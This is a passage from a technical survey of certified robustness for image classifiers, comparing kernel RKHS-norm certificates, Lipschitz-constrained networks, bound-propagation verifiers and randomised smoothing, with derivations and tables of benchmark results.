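The feature map Φ thus has Lipschitz constant 1, and ‖f‖ is an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of f. Because of the factor ‖z‖‖z′‖, the rescaled inverse kernel has a constant of 1 for inputs of any length, whereas the plain version needed √3 for inputs of length up to 1.

Bietti and Mairal also bound how far Φ(x) moves when the image is shifted or slightly warped. The part of the bound due to shifts is inversely proportional to the scale of the last pooling step, which typically grows exponentially with depth. A classifier with a small norm would therefore be stable under small shifts, even when the shifted image is far from the original in pixel distance.

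This certificate is easy to compute for a convolutional kernel network, which approximates each φ(z) by projecting it onto the feature vectors of a few stored patches. A projection cannot increase distances either, so if the last layer is linear with weights w, ‖w‖ is a Lipschitz constant of the whole model. However, the kernels that classify best have a steeper κ. In their MNIST experiments, Bietti and Mairal used a κ with slope 2.37 at u = 1, which multiplies the Lipschitz constant by √2.37 ≈ 1.54 per layer.

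### Which networks the RKHS contains

An ordinary network unit computes σ(⟨g, z⟩), where g holds its weights and σ is the activation. The RKHS for patches contains a rescaled version, ‖z‖σ(⟨g, z⟩/‖z‖), if σ is smooth enough. To see what "enough" means, write σ(u) = Σ a_j uʲ and κ(u) = Σ b_j uʲ. The feature vector φ(z) has one component for each power j, scaled by √b_j. To produce the term a_j uʲ, the unit needs a weight proportional to a_j/√b_j on that component. Its squared RKHS norm is therefore at most S(‖g‖²), where

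S(t) = Σ (a_j²/b_j) tʲ.

The unit belongs to the RKHS whenever this sum is finite. The ReLU activation does not meet this condition because it has a kink, although rescaling would leave it unchanged. A smoothed ReLU meets the condition for some kernels, including the one with κ(u) = 1/(2 − u).

Applying the same argument layer by layer gives a bound for a whole network. With two convolutional layers and final weights w, it is

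‖f‖² ≤ ‖w‖² S(‖W₂‖² S(‖W₁‖²)).

Here ‖W₁‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared weights. For later layers, the bound uses the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector.

This bound can be very loose. For κ(u) = 1/(2 − u), the coefficient b₁ is 1/4, so a linear unit has S(t) = 4t. Its norm bound is 2‖g‖, although its Lipschitz constant is ‖g‖. Ten layers of linear units would inflate the bound by a factor of 1,024.

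Computing the exact norm of a trained network is impractical because the network, unlike a kernel classifier, is not given as a weighted sum of kernel functions, and evaluating the kernel itself takes too much computation for deep architectures. Bietti and colleagues therefore bound the norm from above and below. They work with ReLU networks without bias terms and hope that what holds for the smoothed network carries over. A proof about the smoothed network can certify the ReLU network only with a bound on the difference between their scores.

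### Lower bounds for training, upper bounds for certificates

The lower bounds start from the fact that ‖f‖ is the largest value of ⟨f, u⟩ over all vectors u of length at most 1. Restricting u to a smaller set can only lower the maximum. Since Φ never increases distances, Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x) has length at most 1 whenever ‖δ‖ ≤ 1, which gives

‖f‖ ≥ max over x and ‖δ‖ ≤ 1 of f(x + δ) − f(x).

The largest gradient norm, max ‖∇f(x)‖, is another lower bound on the RKHS norm. For a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the score by the same number, so both maxima equal the global Lipschitz constant. Computing either one exactly would give a better certificate than the RKHS norm. But Bietti and colleagues search for the maximum within a small batch of training images, using five steps of gradient ascent for the perturbations. The result may be far below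 the true Lipschitz constant, so dividing the margin by it could give a radius that is too large.

These estimates are useful as training penalties because they apply to any architecture and penalize the slope of the network's output, regardless of how the weights produce it. They can also be computed without labels, because they depend on the score and not the loss.

Adversarial training also fits this scheme. If the loss has slope at most 1, the average worst-case loss is at most the ordinary loss plus ε‖f‖. Minimising the worst-case loss therefore minimises a lower bound on the norm-penalised objective. With the logistic loss, the objective only weakly penalises the slope at training images that the network already classifies confidently, and it doesn't limit the slope far from the data.

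A certificate requires an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. For a ReLU network, the product of the layers' spectral norms provides one without the kernel, because ReLU never increases distances. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this product arguably the most popular bound for large networks, but warns that it can be overly conservative. The product is computed as if the direction one layer stretches most were also the direction the next layer stretches most. For example, if one layer multiplies two coordinates by 10 and 0.1 and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10, the product of the norms is 100, even though the two multiplications cancel.

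Bietti and colleagues limit the spectral norms by clipping each layer's singular values after every training step. The loss hardly fell when the limit was tight from the start, so they begin with twice the final limit and lower it gradually.

A certificate requires the spectral norm of each convolution, but Bietti and colleagues rearrange each layer's filters into a matrix and use that matrix's spectral norm, which can be smaller. In *Fantastic Four*, Singla and Feizi (2019) proved that multiplying the matrix's norm by the square root of the number of positions in the filter always gives an upper bound on the convolution's norm. For 3 × 3 filters the factor is 3. In their figures for a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the true norms of the 3 × 3 layers were about 1.6 to 2.7 times the rearranged ones. The VGG-11 network that Bietti and colleagues trained has eight convolutional layers. If each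 layer's norm were too small by a factor of 2, the product would be 256 times too small, and the safe correction multiplies the product by 3⁸, or 6,561.

### The robust margin bound

The norm also limits how often a classifier will fail under attack on new data. Take a binary problem with labels y = ±1, and let err(ε) be the probability that some perturbation of size at most ε makes the classifier get a random new input wrong. Proposition 1 of Bietti and colleagues states that, with high probability over the choice of n training points, every f in the RKHS and every γ > 0 satisfy

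err(ε) ≤ (share of training points with y f(x) < γ + 2ε‖f‖) + a term of order ‖f‖B/(γ√n).

B is the root-mean-square length of the training points' feature vectors, and the last term also hides logarithmic factors.

The proof has three steps. First, a perturbation of size ε lowers y f(x) by at most ε‖f‖, so err(ε) is at most the probability that y f(x) < ε‖f‖. Second, a standard margin bound replaces this probability with a share of the training points, at the price of a threshold higher by γ and the complexity term. That bound requires a limit on the norm set before training. The third step therefore applies it to the limits 1, 2, 4 and so on (and ½, ¼ and so on), and uses the first one that is at least ‖f‖. Rounding up can double the norm, which is where the 2 in 2ε‖f‖ comes from. (The failure probabilities assigned to these cases add up to almost three times the stated total, but correcting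 this only changes a constant inside the logarithm.)

Since ‖f‖ is a Lipschitz constant of f, a correctly classified point has certified radius y f(x)/‖f‖. Dividing the threshold by ‖f‖ therefore shows that the first term of the bound is the share of training points that are misclassified or have a certified radius below 2ε + γ/‖f‖. If nearly all training points have certified radii well above 2ε, few new points will be misclassified under perturbations of size ε.

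A certificate holds with certainty for one particular input, with no assumption about where that input came from. The margin bound holds only if training and test points come from the same distribution, and it covers the average over that distribution, so it can't be used to identify which test points are safe.

The bound can also be numerically weak. Suppose that 95 percent of 50,000 training points have a certified radius of at least 0.5, that B = 10 and that ε = 0.1. With γ = 0.3‖f‖, the first term is 5 percent and the second is about 15 percent before constants and logarithms. Rounding the norm and γ to powers of two can quadruple the second term to 60 percent.

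Given a valid upper bound on ‖f‖ and 10,000 fresh test points, a much better bound on err(ε) is the percentage of those points that are misclassified or lack a certificate at ε, plus 1.2 percentage points for sampling error at 95 percent confidence. The proposition is more useful for explaining why a small norm should help robustness carry over from training data to new data.

### Experiments with VGG-11

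Bietti and colleagues first tested whether the penalties help when training data is scarce. They trained VGG-11 on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 and measured accuracy with no attack. The table gives this accuracy in percent, with and without augmentation (random flips and crops of the training images).

| Regularisation | Augmented | Not augmented |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7 | 43.8 |
| Adversarial training (ℓ2) | 51.3 | 44.4 |
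| Largest change in score | 51.4 | 45.1 |
| Largest gradient norm of the score | 54.8 | 46.4 |
| Gradient norm of the loss | 55.2 | 43.9 |
| Limit on spectral norms | 54.1 | 46.7 |
| Gradient norm of the loss and limit on spectral norms | 55.3 | 46.9 |

The gains are a few percentage points, and combining the two kinds of bound improves little on the better one in each column. Bietti and colleagues chose the settings using 10,000 labelled validation images, ten times as many as they trained on. With only 1,000 validation images, the combined method still reached 55.3 percent with augmentation but fell to 45.1 percent without it.

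The robustness experiments used the same network, trained on CIFAR-10 with augmentation and attacked with 40 steps of projected gradient descent. The results are plotted as accuracy under attack against ordinary accuracy. Adversarial training did best where ordinary accuracy was high, and the penalty on the largest change in score was useful against large perturbations. Limiting the spectral norms gives the only bounds that could support a certificate, but on its own it was the least effective at improving measured robustness and did not produce robust networks. It helped when combined with adversarial training.

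As Bietti and colleagues strengthened adversarial training, the lower bound on the RKHS norm fell while the upper bound, the product of spectral norms, rose. When they instead penalized the score's change or gradient, the two bounds stayed closer together. They suggest that adversarial training separates whole balls around the training images, which may take a more complex function than separating the images alone. The network would then be stable near the data without having a small global norm, and a certificate based on that norm would capture little of its robustness.

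This reading is plausible but not proved. Bietti and colleagues computed the lower bound on 1,000 training images, where adversarial training flattens the score, so a fall was to be expected. The product can rise while the true Lipschitz constant stays the same, as the example with factors of 10 and 0.1 shows. Bietti and colleagues also used the lower bound in place of ‖f‖ to plot normalised margins. This overstates the margins, so the plots can suggest which penalty strength is better but can't guarantee any error rate.

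### Later evidence and uses

Other studies also find that adversarial training increases norm-based bounds. In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant rose throughout adversarial training, and much faster when the training images were hard to classify. In *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Xiao, Fan and colleagues trained 88 VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They divided the product of the layers' Frobenius norms by the margin, and this ratio was consistently larger for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones. Part of the difference may come from the margins, which they measured on attacked images for the adversarially trained networks and on clean images for the ordinary ones.

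Xiao and colleagues also show that such bounds are too large to be useful. They bound the gap between training and test error under attack for deep networks, without replacing the adversary by a worst-case change of ε‖f‖ as Proposition 1 does. An adversarially trained VGG-19 had an error under attack of 0.02 percent on its training images and 58.92 percent on test images. The norm-based bounds for their VGG networks on CIFAR-10 exceed 10⁹, although no gap can exceed 100 percent. *Bridging the Gap* (2024) proves a bound for deep networks that differs from the standard non-adversarial bound only in how it measures the size of the inputs.

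Outside robustness, *FSP-Laplace* (2024) penalises a network's RKHS norm to improve uncertainty estimates from Bayesian networks. It estimates the norm by evaluating the network at a sample of points and computing the norm of the smallest-norm interpolant. This is a lower bound on the true norm, so it works as a penalty but cannot certify a radius. The exact formula in *Lipschitz bounds for integral kernels* is more useful for certification because it also covers the kernels of infinitely wide two-layer networks with random Gaussian weights, including those with ReLU activations. We can directly compute the norm of a classifier trained with such a kernel, so certifying it does not require bounds on layers.

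## How certificates for deep networks compare

Deep networks have RKHS norms too, but the best methods for certifying them do not use those norms. Some networks are built from layers that cannot lengthen a perturbation, which bounds the network's Lipschitz constant. Verifiers propagate a box of perturbed images through the network. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes the most common prediction.

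### Layers with Lipschitz constant 1

Multiplying the spectral norms of a network's layers gives a valid Lipschitz constant, but the error compounds with depth. If each of ten layers makes the bound 1.45 times too large, the product is 41 times too large, close to the factor of 39.9 that Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated for a network without special training. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, as Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) reports one method that lowers the bound on CIFAR-10 from 35.45 to 13.58. Under the single-constant rule, which divides the margin by √2 L, this increases the certified radius for a margin of 10 from 0.20 to 0.52.

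The alternative is to choose layers whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. A chain of such layers also has a constant of at most 1, however long it is, so the certified ℓ2 radius is

margin / √2.

For example, a margin of 0.2 certifies a radius of 0.2/√2 ≈ 0.141, or about 36/255, the smallest perturbation size in the standard ℓ2 tests. The factor of √2 does not loosen the bound if the final layer's weight vectors are orthonormal, because the difference between any two of them then has length exactly √2.

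Limiting the norms is not enough, because a limited network may be unable to represent the function we want. For example, the score |x| − 1 on the real line equals 2 at x = 3, and the decision boundary is at distance 2. A ReLU network can compute |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), but each of its two layers has norm √2. The product of these norms gives a Lipschitz bound of 2, so the certified radius is only 1. Shrinking both layers to norm 1 halves the bound, but the network then computes |x|/2, which has half the slope.

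*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2019) proved that this problem is general. A network must be linear if its gradient norm is 1 almost everywhere, every weight matrix has spectral norm at most 1, and the activation is elementwise, nondecreasing and 1-Lipschitz. ReLU reduces the gradient norm because it passes on no gradient when a unit is off.

"Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation" proposes an activation that sorts its inputs instead of setting negative ones to zero. The simplest version, MaxMin, takes a pair of units and outputs the larger value, then the smaller. Sorting only reorders the gradient's entries, so its length stays the same. To compute |x|, the first layer sends x to (x, −x)/√2, sorting gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the final weights (1, −1)/√2 return |x|. Both layers have norm 1, so the certified radius at x = 3 is 2, which is the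 exact distance to the decision boundary.

An ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can move each score of a network with Lipschitz constant K by up to Kε. The gap between two scores can therefore shrink by up to 2Kε, so the certified radius is margin/(2K). Anil and colleagues instead state the condition as margin > Kε/2, which would certify radii four times as large. The scores x and −x, for which K = 1, show that this is wrong. At x = 1 the margin is 2 and the decision changes at a distance of 1, but their condition would certify any distance below 4.

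### Scaling up Lipschitz networks

The weight matrices should be orthogonal, so that they rotate or reflect the gradient without changing its length. Earlier methods computed an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained parameters at every training step, which made large networks slow to train. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) updates the orthogonal matrix directly, by multiplying it by another orthogonal matrix close to the identity. It approximates the second matrix with a few terms of a power series and corrects the accumulated error once per pass through the training data.

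Each block of the network rotates the channels of the image representation, shifts some channels by one pixel, rotates back, applies another orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of some channels. None of these steps can increase the distance between two images. The shifts replace convolutions, because a convolution that treats each channel separately and preserves all distances can only be a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

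The certificate's accuracy depends on how close the matrices are to orthogonal. With 32 blocks and three orthogonal multiplications in each, a 0.1 percent error in every norm could add up to a 10 percent error in the Lipschitz constant. The correction therefore matters for the guarantee as well as for stable training.

On CIFAR-10, a 2021 network with orthogonal convolutions had a certified accuracy of 61.4 percent at radius 36/255. LipNeXt reaches 73.2 percent with 256 million parameters and no additional training data. Increasing its size from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by 2 points but lowered it at 108/255 from 45.9 to 43.3 percent. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on a small dataset. When they added images generated by a diffusion model and doubled the network's size, certified accuracy rose to 81.7 percent at 36/255 and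 55.8 percent at 108/255.

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, LipNeXt with two billion parameters certifies 41.2 percent of the test images at radius 36/255. An earlier network with 86 million parameters certified 40.7 percent with generated data and 37.6 percent without it. At radius 1, the best LipNeXt model certifies 22.4 percent, compared with 14.2 percent for a much smaller predecessor. In a test with 400 of the classes, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 percent. Increasing the depth from 64 to 128 blocks brought no further gain.

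Brau and colleagues emphasise that a certificate requires a single forward pass. When the network's Lipschitz constant is 1 by construction, we can compute the certificate from the scores alone.

### Boxes and case splits

Bound propagation, the usual approach for ℓ∞ perturbations, starts with a box around the image and computes a box that contains all possible values in each layer. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the simplest version, interval bound propagation. If a box has centre c and half-widths r, a linear layer with weights W and offset b turns it into a box with

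centre Wc + b and half-widths |W| r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU is then applied to both ends of every interval. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class exceeds the highest possible score of every rival, no perturbation in the box can change the decision. SAVer's intervals for support vector machines follow the same principle.

Interval bounds do not track the dependence between units that share an input. For example, the score max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) − 0.5 at x = 3 is at distance 2.5 from the decision boundary. If x can change by up to ε, the first term is at least 3 − ε and the second at most 2 + ε, so the score is at least 0.5 − 2ε. This certifies a radius of only 0.25. A verifier that keeps the terms as linear functions of x can certify the full 2.5. For changes below 2, both units stay on, so the score is x − (x − 1) − 0.5 = 0.5 exactly.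 For larger changes the second unit may switch off, and bounding it from above by a straight line extends the proof to 2.5.

Rotations are another problem for boxes. Turning the plane by 45 degrees preserves all distances, but it makes the smallest enclosing box √2 times as wide. After eight such turns, every point is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times too wide. So the orthogonal layers that make ℓ2 certificates tight can make interval bounds very loose.

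Even linear bounds lose precision over many layers. A complete verifier such as α,β-CROWN therefore combines them with branch and bound. If the bound is inconclusive, the verifier picks a ReLU unit whose input could have either sign and treats the two signs as separate cases. The unit is linear in each case, so the bounds become tighter. Given enough time, this procedure either proves the decision safe or finds a counterexample. But splitting on 50 units can produce about 10¹⁵ cases, so in practice the verifier runs out of time on many problems.

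### Training networks that a verifier can handle

Adversarial training alone does not make verification feasible. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 that kept 42.0 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The verifier failed on all of the first ten images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. With so small a sample, the true share of images it could verify might be as high as 26 percent at 95 percent confidence. That is still below 42 percent, so the verifier could not prove much of the robustness measured under attack.

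Certified training minimises a bound on the worst-case loss along with the ordinary training objective. MTL-IBP, one of the leading methods, uses

α × (loss computed from the interval bounds) + (1 − α) × (loss under attack).

The true worst-case loss is at least the loss under attack and at most the interval loss. Raising α makes the network easier to verify but lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. Melis and colleagues replace the attack term with one that trains the network to match, on attacked images, the class probabilities that an adversarially trained network assigns to the unaltered images.

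For the CIFAR-10 network at a perturbation radius of 8/255, accuracy under attack was 36.7 percent and certified accuracy was 35.8 percent, so less than 1 percent of the test images remained undecided. The tradeoff was lower accuracy on unaltered images, 53.7 percent compared with 73.6 percent for the adversarially trained network.

Training with interval bounds works better than training with tighter ones. Melis and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this to tighter relaxations making the training objective discontinuous and hard to optimise. Training with interval bounds also shapes the weights so that those bounds become tighter, so they can be good for a network trained with them even though they are poor for an ordinary one.

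Progress at the larger perturbation size, 8/255, has nearly stopped. After careful tuning, Kaulen and colleagues reached 35.35 percent certified accuracy with the basic form of interval bound propagation, which dates from 2019. The new method of Melis and colleagues is only half a point better. SortNet, an earlier architecture whose Lipschitz constant is 1 by design, does better than both at 40.39 percent. At 2/255, however, the method of Melis and colleagues reaches 65.08 percent, compared with 56.94 percent for SortNet.

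Many of these figures are somewhat too high because researchers commonly choose the training settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings on separate validation images, almost all the CIFAR-10 results were worse. They followed the common practice in their main experiments so that others could compare the results.

### The 2026 verification competition

The annual competition for neural network verifiers independently tests what complete verification can do. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for thirteen tools run on rented computers of similar cost. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer. Scores were then scaled so that every benchmark counted equally.

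| Tool | Score in the main track | Problems solved | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |

Vibecheck's developers call it "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model wrote the program from instructions. Vibecheck came within 3 percent of the winner. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools combine linear bounds with branch and bound and run on graphics processors.

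The last column of the table matters to anyone relying on a certificate, because a verifier's answer is a proof only if the program is correct, and rounding errors can change the answer close to a decision boundary. For this year's competition, Ladner and colleagues stopped accepting counterexamples slightly outside the permitted region, because under the old rule a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. In the long run, they want verifiers to output proofs that another program can check.

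One of the new benchmarks uses six networks that are difficult to verify even after certified training. Four are for CIFAR-10 and two are for TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Before selecting the problems, the benchmark's proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. One CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy of 66.04 percent at 2/255, with 658 images undecided, so its true robust accuracy is between 66.04 and 72.62 percent. A wider version of the same network had a certified accuracy of only 60.28 percent, but 1,433 images were undecided. With this time limit, α,β-CROWN cannot determine which of the two is more robust. For the narrower CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, far fewer images timed out, and the range is only 35.49 to 36.83 percent.

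Verifying whole test sets takes a lot of computation. Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours for the MTL-IBP networks they selected at 2/255. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced this to 208 hours without changing which networks offered the best trade-offs. They argue that researchers should aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of relying on longer time limits.

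### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into a new one with a guarantee. The new classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, asks the original (or base) classifier for a class, and repeats this with fresh noise. Its prediction is the most frequent answer. Let p_A be the probability of that class under noise and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The certified ℓ2 radius is

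(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.05, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.64, so the radius is 0.73. If we know only p_A, we must allow for p_B = 0.1, and the radius falls to 0.64.

To derive the formula, we ask how low the probability of class A could be at another input x′, at distance r from x. Noisy copies of x and x′ follow two overlapping Gaussian distributions. The ratio of their densities depends only on the position along the line from x to x′, and it rises towards x′. For a fixed probability at x, the base classifier that makes class A least likely at x′ therefore gives that class to all the points farthest back along the line. These points form a half-space. The probability of class A at x′ is then

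Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ).

By the same argument, the probability of the runner-up can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). This upper bound equals the lower bound on the top class's probability when r is the certified radius.

A base classifier that divides the space by parallel planes in this way has exactly the probabilities p_A and p_B at x, and its smoothed decision changes as soon as the perturbation exceeds the radius, so no larger radius is correct for every classifier with these probabilities. The angular radius for Gaussian kernels is optimal in the same sense, given only the score at x and the RKHS norm. In both cases we can write down the worst-case classifier, so computing the certificate requires no search.

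Smoothing also certifies a radius by dividing a margin by a Lipschitz constant. Applying Φ⁻¹ to a smoothed class probability gives a function with Lipschitz constant at most 1/σ, however steep or discontinuous the base classifier is. The difference between two such functions has a constant of at most 2/σ, and dividing the margin Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) by 2/σ gives the certified radius. The noise provides the smoothness that a kernel classifier gets from its kernel and its norm.

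### The cost of sampling

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so we estimate it by running the base classifier on many noisy copies of the image. The certificate uses a lower confidence limit for p_A. If we accept a 0.1 percent risk of error, then in the best case, where every copy gets the same class, the largest radius we can certify is 2.46σ with 1,000 copies, 3.20σ with 10,000 and 3.81σ with 100,000. Using 100 times as much computation therefore increases the radius by only about half.

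Adding more noise can also increase the radius, but it hides details of the image. Certifying a radius of 1 from p_A alone requires a probability of 0.977 with σ = 0.5 but only 0.841 with σ = 1. Whether 0.841 is easier to reach depends on how well the classifier performs under the additional noise.

The guarantee has a small chance of being false. If that chance is 0.1 percent per image, up to ten of 10,000 certificates would be wrong on average. Delattre and colleagues also found mistakes in how earlier work divided this risk when estimating both p_A and p_B. Splitting it equally between the two classes is not enough, because the samples determine which classes those are. Dividing the risk among all the classes is safe, but with 1,000 classes it makes the confidence intervals much wider. Delattre and colleagues use a first set of samples to group the unlikely classes together, then divide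 the risk among the groups.

Using both probabilities matters most when no class has a majority. If p_A = 0.4 and p_B = 0.1, the formula gives a radius of 0.51σ, whereas using p_A alone gives no certificate.

### Denoising before classification

An ordinary image classifier does badly on very noisy images. Earlier methods trained it on noisy images, but newer ones first remove the noise with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to predict noise. The denoiser and the classifier together count as one base classifier, so the same proof still establishes the certificate.

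The typical ImageNet test in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) combines a diffusion model with a pretrained classifier that is 88.6 percent accurate on unaltered images. It certifies 250 images with noise levels between 1 and 2. With 250 images, a certified accuracy near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

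Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, show what limits this approach. If the denoiser estimates the noise ε as ε̂, it returns

x + σ(ε − ε̂)

instead of the clean image x. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between the clean and the denoised images grew with σ. A classifier that has only seen clean images may get such images wrong. Hedayatnia and colleagues therefore search for noise that causes the largest classification error after denoising, and train the classifier on the results. They report that this significantly improves certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, beyond the best earlier results for ℓ2 perturbations.

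Adversarial training has a different role here than in the certificates for kernels or Lipschitz networks. It raises p_A, which increases the radius in the formula. The proof holds whether or not the adversarial search found the worst noise.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

The next table lists the highest deterministic results reported by Hu et al., Melis et al., and Ladner et al. SortNet and MTL-IBP are older methods, but the MTL-IBP result comes from the new benchmark in the 2026 competition.

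| Dataset | Perturbation | Method | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt, with generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 72/255 | LipNeXt, with generated images | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 | LipNeXt, with generated images | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | MTL-IBP, verified with α,β-CROWN | 83.5% | 66.0% |
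| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ perturbation of 2/255 has a Euclidean length of at most 0.43, or 111/255, so an ℓ2 certificate of that radius covers it. LipNeXt certifies 55.8 percent of images at 108/255, so its certified accuracy against ℓ∞ perturbations of 2/255 should be slightly lower. The network with the 66.0 percent result was trained for this kind of perturbation, but verifying it can take 1,000 seconds per image instead of one forward pass.

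An ℓ∞ perturbation of size 8/255 can have an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, more than four times the largest ℓ2 size tested on CIFAR-10. This is one reason the certified accuracies at 8/255 are so much lower.

### Kernel classifiers beside the networks

The tables of certified accuracy in Hu and colleagues and in Melis and colleagues list only neural networks. The same tests would be easy to apply to a kernel classifier, since the norm certificate needs little more than the scores, but we can predict a poor result for a narrow kernel. For a binary Gaussian kernel classifier with no offset and γ = 0.125, certifying a radius of 36/255 requires a normalised margin of 0.071. If the kernel values between different test images are close to zero, the squared normalised margins of those images add up to at most about 1, so only about 200 of 10,000 images (2 percent) could reach the required margin. A wider kernel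 raises the limit on this sum and requires a smaller margin, so the argument does not rule out better results.

The closest comparison is on MNIST. Ranzato and Zanella's verifier certified a support vector machine at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03 for all 100 images tested. For neural networks, Melis and colleagues certify 98.5 percent of the whole test set at 0.1 and 94.0 percent at 0.3. In Ranzato and Zanella's comparison, however, a network with ordinary training had only 10 percent of its images certified at 0.03. Certified training and better verifiers account for most of the difference.

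| Method | Norm | Guarantee | Cost per input | Special training? | Largest dataset | Reported certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel norm and local gradient bounds | ℓ2 | Deterministic | One evaluation for the norm; a sum over all pairs of training points for the gradient | No | MNIST | Mean radius of 0.058 on MNIST (gradient bound) |
| SAVer for support vector machines | ℓ∞ | Deterministic | At most 0.5 seconds | No | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | 100% of 100 MNIST images at 0.03 |
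| Lipschitz networks | Mostly ℓ2 | Deterministic | One forward pass | Yes | ImageNet | 81.7% on CIFAR-10 and 41.2% on ImageNet at 36/255 |
| Bound propagation with case splits | Mostly ℓ∞ | Deterministic | Up to 1,000 seconds | Needed for good results | TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 66.0% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 |
| Randomised smoothing | ℓ2 | Probabilistic | Thousands of forward passes | Noisy training images or a denoiser | ImageNet | Radius of at most 3.81σ with 100,000 samples |

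Kernel classifiers have some advantages over deep networks. We can compute the RKHS norm exactly for any trained kernel classifier, whereas a network needs a special architecture before its Lipschitz bound is useful. Training a kernel classifier is a convex problem for the common losses, so the result does not depend on the initialization. Certified training of networks needs a schedule that gradually enlarges the perturbations, and Kaulen and colleagues used 300 training runs per method on each benchmark to find good settings. The kernel certificate follows from one application of Cauchy–Schwarz and can be checked by hand, while complete verification of networks relies on large programs that sometimes return wrong results.

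Networks did better because they learn their features, whereas a Gaussian kernel fixes its feature vectors before training starts. A Lipschitz network can learn to ignore changes that do not matter for the class and respond to those that do, while its Lipschitz constant stays at 1. Larger networks and more data can therefore increase the margin without weakening the bound. Including the bound in training does not by itself explain the networks' advantage, because kernel training has always penalised the RKHS norm, which the norm certificate uses.

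The LipNeXt model with the best ImageNet result at 36/255 is 57.0 percent accurate on unaltered images, compared with 88.6 percent for the pretrained classifier used for smoothing. Smoothing can start from the more accurate model because it places no limit on how steep the base classifier is, but it requires thousands of forward passes and carries a small risk of error.

The two approaches can also be combined. If a Gaussian kernel classifier f takes its features from a network with Lipschitz constant 1, then √(2γ)‖f‖ is a valid Lipschitz constant for the combined classifier with respect to the pixels, because the network cannot increase the distance between two images. The kernel classifier could use learned features and still have an exactly computable norm and convex training.
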